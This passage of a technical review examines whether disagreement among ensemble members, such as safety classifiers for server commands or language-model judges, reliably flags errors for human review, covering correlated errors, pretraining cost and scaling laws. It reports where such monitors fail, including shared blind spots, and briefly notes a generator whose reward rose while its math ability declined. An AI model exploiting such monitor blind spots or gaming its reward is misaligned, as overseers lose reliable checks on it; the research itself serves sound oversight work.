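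*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a generator is trained on the average of M unbiased reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. That guarantee fails when the members share a bias, and the paper names fine-tuning from one base model as a likely source of correlated errors. The T5 experiments show that separately pretrained members can share biases too. Even using models from different developers may not solve this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained on the average verdict of four such models eventually got worse at math problems while its reward kept rising.

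### Better choices and better deferral

Most of these results concern averaging, so they are only indirect evidence about deferral. Better choices suggest that the members' errors were less correlated overall, but a deferral signal depends on how the correlation varies from one input to the next, as the earlier calculation showed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point about this line of work that using different seeds or models does not guarantee that the members' errors will differ on the outputs that optimization reaches.

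Eisenstein and colleagues tried one rule that uses disagreement directly. It subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, which penalized outputs on which the members disagreed. For the largest pretrain ensemble, this lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on replies. With the smallest models, it raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1%.

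This result counts against using disagreement as a penalty, but it doesn't settle whether disagreement is useful for deferral. Best-of-n selection must always keep some output, and a fixed penalty can discard an excellent one merely because its scores, though all high, vary between members. A system that can defer must detect whether the output it is about to use is bad, and the ranking test described earlier would assess how well disagreement does this. Eisenstein and colleagues don't report such a test, but they released all 15 pretrained checkpoints, so others could run one.

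The closest direct evidence is Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' favorable ranking result for the larger separately trained language models. Given this and the T5 results, a pretrain ensemble probably gives a better deferral signal than a fine-tune ensemble, but how much better is unknown.

### The cost of repeated pretraining

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, that is 9.6 × 10²¹ operations. Fine-tuning the same model once on 100,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10¹⁸, or 1,600 times fewer. A fine-tune ensemble of five therefore takes hardly more compute to train than one model, while a pretrain ensemble of five takes almost exactly five times as much. If fine-tuning updates all the weights, both ensembles need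 the same resources to run, since each consists of five full models.

A developer might save money by having the members share only the first part of pretraining. The formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to their branching experiment on small models roughly estimates what that would save and lose. The table assumes five members and counts compute in complete pretraining runs.

| Share of pretraining in common | Compute for five members | Spread kept, by the formula |
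|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 runs | 100% |
| 1% | 4.96 runs | 89% |
| 10% | 4.6 runs | 69% |
| 50% | 3.0 runs | 37% |
| 90% | 1.4 runs | 18% (extrapolated) |

Sharing the first tenth of training saves only 8% of the compute but loses 31% of the spread. Cutting the shared portion from half of training to a tenth takes the compute of 1.6 more runs and recovers 32 percentage points of spread, while separating the remaining tenth recovers 31 points with 0.4 of a run. So a developer with enough compute to pretrain members separately for most of training should usually separate them from the start.

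Many developers fine-tune checkpoints that somebody else pretrained, so they can build a pretrain ensemble only if the same model is available with several pretraining seeds.

### Public models with several pretraining seeds

Several research groups have released such models, mostly to study how much chance affects training.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Pretraining seeds per size |
|---|---|---|
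| T5 checkpoints from *Helping or Herding?* | 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion | 5 |
| MultiBERTs | 109 million (BERT base) | 25 |
| Pythia, with the PolyPythias runs | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion, on each of 25 datasets | 3 |
| Delphi | 11 sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 |

Changing only the random seed used in pretraining can alter a model's answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 Pythia pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five model sizes. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs at the end of training was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models required too much compute. They also mention a set of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, but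 its developers have not released the models.

Some pretraining runs go wrong. van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten largest Pythia models, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower accuracy. A bad member can often disagree with the others without having learned anything they haven't, which would raise disagreement and trigger needless questions. Before measuring spread, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped any Pythia run whose loss was well above the median for its model size, which left six to ten members. A developer can do the same, though dropping too many runs would remove some real variety.

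In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained three complete runs per dataset only at the largest model size, where the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds could reach 2 percentage points. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third runs at 25% of the target compute budget. If an ensemble mixed a finished run with two unfinished ones, its members would disagree partly because they had been trained for different lengths, so it is safer to take checkpoints from the same training step.

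Delphi has the largest of these models, and its training data include code and mathematics as well as web text, so it is probably the best starting point in the table for a classifier of server commands. But its developer, the open research project Marin, describes the models as research artifacts. According to Marin's description of one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the models have had no instruction tuning or safety training, and those trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance on standard benchmarks.

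Using any of these families means giving up stronger checkpoints that exist in only one version. That can be a bad trade, since the choice of starting checkpoint strongly affected the reward models in *RewardUQ*. A developer can fine-tune both a public multi-seed family and the best single checkpoint, then compare how many errors each leaves after the same number of deferrals.

Nobody appears to have repeated the reward-model comparison with larger models. The closest evidence comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured the spread of next-token predictions in several of these families. By their figures, the spread for the smallest Delphi models was about 8% to 9% of the average member's reducible loss, depending on the estimate of irreducible loss. For the 9.7-billion-parameter models it was 9% to 14%, even after a correction for having only three members. The other 86% or more produced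 no disagreement, even though the members were pretrained separately. Part of that error comes from the models' limited size, and part may come from the training text and architecture, which all three shared.

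## Varying the data, the architecture or the developer

Besides changing the pretraining seed, a developer can train members on different examples, give them different architectures, or use models that different companies built.

### Training members on different examples

Schemes for varying the data differ mainly in how many examples two members share. In resampling, each member trains on a sample as large as the dataset, drawn with replacement, so some examples repeat and about 37% are left out. In cross-validation, the developer splits the data into equal parts (folds), usually five, and trains each member on all but one of them. With disjoint subsets, no two members train on the same example.

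| Scheme, for five members | Share of examples each member sees | Share of those that another member also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | 100% | 100% |
| Five folds | 80% | 75% |
| Resampling | about 63% | about 63% |
| Disjoint subsets | 20% | 0% |

Suppose the fine-tuning data for a safety classifier include only one command that deletes a backup. If each of five members omits a different fifth of the data, four of them train on that command. If the members train on disjoint subsets instead, only one does, and the other four may classify such commands as safe. Disagreement among the five shows that the answer depends on very few examples. But most members are worse than a model trained on all the data, which might have classified the command correctly. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) notes that earlier researchers found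 image classifiers trained on subsets too inaccurate to make good ensembles.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement comes from the data and how much from the seed. For most tasks they made 25 versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each. Every version kept all the examples but gave them different random weights. Mutual information then splits into two parts:

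data part = entropy of the overall pool − mean entropy of the 25 pools, one per version

seed part = mean entropy of those 25 pools − mean entropy of the individual networks.

| Task | Training examples | Starting point | Data part relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 50,000 | Random weights | 0.11 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | Random weights | 0.30 |
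| News articles, 4 topics | 120,000 | Pretrained language model | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 900 | Frozen pretrained features | 0.66 |

The seed produced most of the disagreement in every task. The data mattered more in the two tasks that started from a pretrained model than in the others, as expected if a shared checkpoint weakens the effect of the seed. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Dataset size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since cutting the 10-class photograph dataset to a twentieth of its size only raised the ratio from 0.11 to 0.21.

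An ensemble that varies only the seed would largely miss the data part, which is 40% of the total at a ratio of 0.66. But Jain and Bates kept the pretrained model fixed, so neither part includes the uncertainty left by pretraining. They also measured how much the models disagreed, but not whether the disagreement fell on errors. Resampling had made little difference to how well Gleave and Irving's reward models ranked their errors.

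Disagreement that comes from missing data can be misleading. A fold member may differ from the rest because it never saw a rare kind of case that the full dataset covers well. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble of five members trained on different folds with an ensemble of five members trained on all the data with different seeds. Both used networks that outline structures in medical scans and retinal photographs.

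The seed ensemble was better calibrated than the fold ensemble on all three datasets. Ranking cases by disagreement also worked slightly better with it, with AURCs of 0.093, 0.044 and 0.055 against 0.097, 0.046 and 0.057, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Part of the seed ensemble's advantage may come from giving each member 25% more data. On two of the datasets, the fold ensemble's uncertainty more closely matched where human experts disagreed. Neither ensemble was consistently better on images from other hospitals or patient groups.

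Kirscher and colleagues recommend ensembles that vary the random seed for deciding which cases to refer to a person, and ensembles that vary the training fold for estimating ambiguity. They also found that seven of 14 published studies called a fold ensemble a "deep ensemble", so anyone judging an ensemble should check which data each member was trained on.

### Different architectures and training methods

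Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with dozens of others, mostly of similar accuracy, and counted the test images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. This number was lowest when the models differed only in seed. It rose when they differed in settings such as the learning rate, then in architecture, then in training objective, and was highest when they were trained on different datasets.

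The standard classifier was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, a model trained to match web images with text, was 75.5% accurate. Pooling the two raised accuracy to 83.4%. Pooling works this well only if the member that is right tends to be more confident. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found such a pattern with CLIP, another model trained on images and text, which was better on human-made objects while the standard classifier was better on nature. Two classifiers that differed only in their seed showed no such specialization.

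Even weaker models could improve an ensemble. Combining a classifier that was 82.9% accurate with others that were at most 77.4% accurate raised accuracy to 86.7%. These results concern accuracy, not deferral, but they suggest that a second architecture trained on the same data probably adds less variety than a model trained on other data.

### A large model with a small partner

Running several large models is expensive, but the second member doesn't have to be large. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, paired a large image classifier with a much smaller one that had a different architecture and its own pretraining. They fine-tuned the two separately and combined their raw outputs, or logits, as

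pooled logit = a · (large model's logit) + b · (small model's logit),

choosing a and b to minimize the log loss on held-out data.

For a yes-or-no question, suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.3, and the large model's logit for "safe" is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the small model agrees, with a logit of 1, the pooled logit is 1.9 and the probability is 87%. If the small model disagrees, with a logit of −1, the pooled logit is 1.3 and the probability falls to 79%. The answer is still "safe", but the system is more likely to defer.

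Zhou and colleagues report that pairing a large model with a small one improves accuracy, error ranking and selective classification by up to 10% to 15%, for 10% to 20% more computation. An ensemble of two large models would need 100% more. Error ranking improved for every pair they tried, including some where the small model added almost no computation. It improved about as much when they kept the large model's answers and used the pair only to set the confidence, so better answers don't explain all of the improvement.

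The weights were essential because, with equal weights, a poor partner could make the pair much less accurate than the large model alone, as the inaccurate members did in the chest X-ray ensemble described earlier. The experiments covered only image classification, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from the separate pretraining. Still, a developer who already has one fine-tuned model can test a small partner from another pretraining run with little compute.

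### Useful disagreement between related models

The evidence so far favors members with different histories, but closely related members can sometimes give a useful signal. In *EMoE*, Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) studied image generators built as mixtures of experts. Some layers in these generators have several alternative versions, called experts, and the model normally blends their outputs. The researchers assembled the generators from public checkpoints without further training, and estimated that training one expert from scratch would cost about $600,000.

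To measure disagreement, they ran each expert's version of the first such layer separately, starting from the same random noise. Later layers blended the experts as usual. They computed the variance of the network's internal values across the four resulting paths after the first of 25 generation steps, so a system could stop before generating a full image.

On 40,000 English prompts, the match between images and prompts worsened steadily but slightly as disagreement rose. The average match score fell from 31.6 in the quarter of prompts with the least disagreement to 31.2 in the quarter with the most. Translating prompts into Finnish lowered the score much more, from 31.4 to 16.4, and disagreement separated Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739.

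Most of these tests used experts with different styles, such as photographs and anime, so some of the disagreement could have reflected style rather than uncertainty. Berry and colleagues therefore repeated the English test with four versions of one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.2 to 1.5. Disagreement between these versions still indicated which prompts would produce worse images.

This is a good reason to test related members before dismissing them. It is weaker evidence that they are enough for deferral, because the Finnish result came from the experts with different styles, and separating languages is easier than finding individual errors. Berry and colleagues warn that the method fails if the experts behave almost identically.

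### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Models from different developers usually differ in data, architecture and training method, so their errors might be nearly independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

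| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the reason members share a wrong answer hardly matters for deferral.

With the other measured features held fixed, two models from the same developer agreed on more of their joint errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on 13.5 percentage points more of their joint errors than two models of average accuracy. Models with different names may also be essentially the same model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than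 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

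Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and that each gives the correct option its average probability across questions, with the rest spread evenly over the other options. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of 0.28. A CAPA of zero would mean that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies.

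Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. This is a problem for any system in which one model reviews another's proposed actions.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

The earlier formula for the pooled error variance gives a convenient way to express such correlations. If M members have errors with an average correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

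effective members = M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent ones. However many members a developer adds, this number can't exceed 1/r.

Three papers have applied this idea to language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) study models acting as judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models.

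| Study | Answers pooled | Average correlation | Effective members | Most that adding members could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Hossain and colleagues found that the dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

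Average correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No vote among the models can answer those problems correctly, but a deferral system might still flag some of them, because the models may have given different wrong answers.

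Multiple-choice questions leave models less room to give different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Accuracy can matter more than variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked directly at the errors that disagreement would miss. They asked 15 models from five families to judge fixed claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

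false agreement = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the activations, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

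The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the remaining model's, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, the figure is 9.8% again, because its higher error rate cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

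Choosing models for variety may not be easy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports on ensembles selected for differences in how their members seemed to have been trained. Their members gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than members of other equally capable ensembles, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

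Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test for shared errors that needs no labels. The developer gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

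### Making unlike models comparable

An ensemble of different models also needs more setup than one fine-tuned from a single checkpoint. Different language models split text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities often can't be compared directly. The simplest solution is to have every member give the same kind of final answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and compare those. Longer answers have to be compared by meaning, or differences in wording will be counted as uncertainty.

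The members' probabilities may also be on different scales. If one model assigns 95% whenever another assigns 75%, the variance between them is high even when they have the same information. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to apply temperature scaling to each model before pooling. Scaling each member by a different amount can change how the ensemble ranks inputs by disagreement.

Unequal skill is harder to fix. Suppose a strong safety classifier is wrong on 5% of 1,000 commands and a weak one on 25%, with independent errors. They disagree on 275 commands, and an operator who reviews all of them would catch about 38 of the strong classifier's 50 errors. If the second classifier were as accurate as the first and still independent, the operator would catch about 48 errors by reviewing only 95 commands. Most disagreements with a weak member come from its own mistakes, which is another reason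 to learn each member's weight in the ensemble from held-out data.

### Disagreement between developers' models as a reason to ask

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a way to compare models that avoids several of these difficulties. One model writes an answer and a second model reads it. The system then computes the second model's surprise:

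surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens).

If the second model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8, its surprise is 1.25, and if the probability is 0.05, its surprise is 20. The check is fast because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the second model's surprise detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The results varied a great deal by task. These four pairs each combine models of similar size from different developers:

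| Task | Model answering | Model checking | AUROC, own entropy | AUROC, checker's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Trivia with a source text | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Trivia without a source text | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| School math | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.70 |

In the first row, OLMo's own entropy was useless for finding its errors, while Qwen's surprise found them well. On both trivia tasks, the answering model's own entropy worked better. The checker was the more accurate model in all four pairs, which may have helped. Across the multiple-choice pairs, however, the size of the accuracy gap had little relation to how well the method worked. All these models are small by current standards, and more capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which could weaken the signal in larger ones.

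Gorbett and Jana suggest using surprise to choose answers for human review, but their routing experiments sent the hard questions to the second model, not to a person. The difference matters because models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labeled what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from math tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A system that asked a person only when the models disagreed would have missed many cases where the person would have chosen another label. To estimate how many such cases a system misses, a developer can have people label a random sample of the cases on which all members agree.

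## Comparing an ensemble with one larger model

A developer with the budget for several ensemble members could use it for one larger model instead. The two options can be compared on how accurate their predictions are and how well their uncertainty identifies the wrong ones. A single model has no disagreement between members to measure, so its uncertainty has to be measured from its own prediction, for example by entropy.

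The two options can also match in budget in different ways. Suppose an ensemble has four members with 1 billion parameters each.

| Option | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Parameters run per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 1 billion each | The same 20 billion for each | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 billion |
| Larger model, same data | 4 billion | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 billion |
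| Larger model, more data | 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion |

A common rule of thumb is that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the last option is the best single model for the training compute. It also takes half as much compute to run as the others, but it needs twice as much training text.

### Image classifiers that match an ensemble

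The main case for the larger model comes from Abe and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. They trained the members of most of their ensembles separately from random weights, so their objections to ensembles don't depend on the members sharing a checkpoint. An ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint may be open to those objections and also have members that agree too much.

One study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, on photographs of ten kinds of object. It used the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. The ensemble and the single network both scored 0.084 on familiar photographs and 0.210 on a newer, harder set.

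The two options also improved on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar photographs and 0.76 on the newer ones. Some correlation is inevitable, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score, and an image it got badly wrong leaves room for both to do better. But the correlation was about as high between two equally good ensembles, or between two equally good single networks. Pooling therefore didn't seem to fix a different kind of error than extra size did.

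This comparison matched the ensemble and the wider network on accuracy, not compute. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the wider network as having four times the width, which would give it about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the whole ensemble. The result shows that a single network can replicate an ensemble, but perhaps only with more compute. Abe and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on the available compute, and that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

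Engineers often recommend ensembles for unfamiliar data, so Abe and colleagues separately tested ensembles on shifted images. Networks that are more accurate on familiar images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too, and the relation is close to a straight line. An ensemble that was unusually accurate on shifted images, given its accuracy on familiar ones, would be above the line for single networks. The comparison used 137 single networks for the ten-class photographs and 78 for a dataset with many more classes. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, including ensembles that mixed architectures and training methods. They had no special advantage in log loss, Brier score or calibration either.

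For deferral, the more important experiment concerns disagreement itself. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, an ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly:

uncertainty of the pool = variance of the members + average uncertainty of the members.

For members that give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to "safe", this is 0.5 = 0.213 + 0.287. (The variance is twice the 0.107 in the first section because it adds the variances for "safe" and "unsafe".)

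Abe and colleagues measured both parts for 13 ensembles of five networks. The variance was higher on shifted images, as earlier researchers had found. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the variance was nearly the same, with differences that were only a few percent or not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on shifted images because they were individually less sure, and a single network's uncertainty would already reflect much of that change.

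This weakens the claim that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs in a way no single model can. It doesn't show that disagreement is useless for deferral, because the experiment compared averages over two sets of images. Among images on which the members are equally unsure, the ensemble could still be wrong more often on those where the members disagree more.

### Disagreement as an estimate of what more size would change

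Abe and colleagues concluded that disagreement estimates how much a larger model would improve the prediction. Dern and colleagues proved a related result for random-feature models, which compute many fixed, random features of the input and train only the weights that combine them. The proof applies when each model has more features than training examples, so the model can fit every example exactly.

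Suppose we train many such models on the same examples, each with its own random features and no regularization. Dern and colleagues proved that their average prediction approaches that of a single model with infinitely many features. With a limited budget, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features are also likely to make similar predictions. The variance between members then has a simple meaning:

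variance of the members = expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model.

This follows because variance measures the members' distance from their mean, and their mean is the infinitely wide model's prediction. Suppose that model is wrong by 10 on some input, and the members vary around its prediction with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 1, but a member's expected squared error is 10² + 1 = 101, so disagreement measures only the part of the error that a much larger model would remove.

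Neural networks learn their features, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In experiments on house prices, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of neural networks also came closer to a single large network once the members were large enough to fit the training data, though the pattern was weaker than for random-feature models.

### Disagreement shrinks as members grow

If larger models are closer to the same limiting prediction, larger ensemble members should disagree less with each other. Kirsch studies this using ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

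Suppose the predictions of separately trained networks have a variance of 0.12 on some input. The average of 12 such networks has a variance of only 0.01, so the averages of two groups of 12 will nearly agree even though the networks within each group differ. As in Jain and Bates's experiment, the mutual information among all the networks is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. As the groups grow, the disagreement between them goes to zero, and a system that receives only each group's average can't measure the disagreement within them.

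Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on the ten-class photographs, grouping them in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. The pooled prediction was identical each time because it averaged the same 24 networks. But as the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank and gradually became less useful for separating the familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. Part of that decline may come from having fewer groups, since two groups give a noisier measure of disagreement than 24. In a small regression test, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and increased their size from 1 to 64 networks. Disagreement still shrank, even far from the four training points.

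Kirsch then hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. He calls this implicit ensembling. An ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. To investigate the idea, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and tested whether their uncertainty could separate digits from pictures of clothing.

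| Width of each network | Extra mutual information on clothing, compared with digits | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 times | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 times | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 times | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap in disagreement between clothing and digits nearly halved, but disagreement separated the two slightly better. A developer who switches to larger ensemble members may therefore only need to lower the disagreement threshold. The improvement in separation may not be general, since Kirsch notes that other researchers found much worse separation in wider networks of this kind trained on photographs.

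To look for a hidden ensemble, Kirsch searched one of the wide digit classifiers for ten parts that differed as much as possible while still classifying digits well. These parts disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But their pooled entropy was less effective than the original network's entropy for telling clothing images from digits. The result is consistent with the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. Searching for parts that differ might also create differences that have no role in the full network.

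The same approach might provide a measure of disagreement from one large model without training more members. In several pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch removed the step that averages over regions of the image, so that each region produced its own prediction. For one family of classifiers, disagreement between regions ranked images better overall than the original model's entropy. After temperature scaling, this disagreement helped only among the images with the least uncertainty.

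### How fast disagreement shrinks in language models

Shrinking disagreement is less of a problem if the models' errors shrink faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both in public language models and found that each roughly follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

spread ∝ N^−γ

reducible loss ∝ N^−α.

A larger exponent means a faster fall. The first three rows below are for models that differ only in their pretraining seed. The last row is for pairs from two generations of Qwen, Alibaba's language model family, and lists a separate loss exponent for each generation.

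| Models | γ (spread) | α (loss) | Fall in spread at 10 times the size | Fall in reducible loss at 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138 | 0.191 | 27% | 36% |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web text | 0.162 | 0.253 | 31% | 44% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.313 | 37% | 51% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.222 and 0.247 | 24% | 40% and 43% |

Larger members disagree less, as Kirsch found, but their spread makes up a larger share of their reducible loss because it falls more slowly than that loss. In Pythia, the estimated share rises from 8.1% at 14 million parameters to 11.7% at 405 million.

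The size of this trend depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The shares for Pythia assume 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured for any model on the test text. The true value can't be higher, and their fits allow values down to 0.260. A lower value would make the shares smaller and their growth slower. In the public families, the trend would reverse only if the irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20, so the trend's direction is more certain than its size. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives shares of 10% to 42%, depending on the family and the assumed irreducible loss, so more than half of the reducible loss would still produce no disagreement.

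Disagreement also shrinks unevenly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain another language model was about them, and found that the spread between Pythia models fell faster on easy tokens than on difficult ones. Ranking tokens by disagreement could therefore work better even as the overall level falls, though some difficult tokens are random.

After an early phase, more training data hardly changed the spread in their own small models. That fits the view that disagreement depends more on model size than on a shortage of data.

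### Disagreement compared with entropy

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how well disagreement and entropy predicted the members' reducible loss in the test described earlier, which used a reference model in place of the truth. For the largest models tested in each family, the table gives R², the share of variation in the estimated loss that each score accounted for on test text.

| Models | R², disagreement | R², entropy of one member |
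|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Disagreement was a better predictor than entropy in all four families. Entropy is at a disadvantage because it is also high where the next word is random, but that disadvantage is fair in a test for deferral. A simple predictor trained on one model's internal activations did worse than entropy in every family, although it had only 1,152 training examples. But in the researchers' own byte-level models, entropy was better than disagreement at every size.

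For Qwen and Delphi, the reference model came from the same family as the ensemble members, so the test may have missed errors that they all share. The test also doesn't show whether a developer should choose an ensemble or one larger model, because it used the entropy of an ensemble member. A developer needs to know how well a larger model's entropy finds that model's own errors. The language-model experiments described here don't compare that with an ensemble at a matched budget.

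A larger model might also get by with a less accurate uncertainty signal, because it makes fewer errors. Suppose an ensemble is wrong on 100 of 1,000 requests, and an operator who reviews the 100 requests with the most disagreement catches 35 of those errors. A larger model is wrong on only 80 of the same requests, and reviewing the 100 with the highest entropy catches 20. The ensemble has the better signal, but 65 of its errors remain after review, compared with 60 for the larger model.

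### When pooling beats a larger model

The same power laws predict when an ensemble should have a lower loss than a larger model. Pooling reduces the average member's loss by the spread, so the ensemble wins when

spread > average member loss − loss of the larger model.

Suppose an ensemble has S members with N parameters each, and the larger model has S × N parameters and trains on the same data. Under the power laws,

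gain from pooling = c · (1 − 1/S) · N^−γ

gain from size = a · (1 − S^−α) · N^−α,

where c and a are fitted constants. The two gains are equal at

N* = [a(1 − S^−α) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ)).

Because the gain from size shrinks faster, the ensemble should outperform the larger model once its members have more than N* parameters, if the laws still hold at that size.

This example uses two Pythia models, with N in billions of parameters. The fitted exponents are γ = 0.138 and α = 0.191, and c is 0.027. Setting a to 0.228 makes the loss law match the average loss measured at 405 million parameters. These values give the following gains, in nats per byte.

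| Parameters per member | Gain from pooling two members | Gain from one model twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0135 | 0.0282 |
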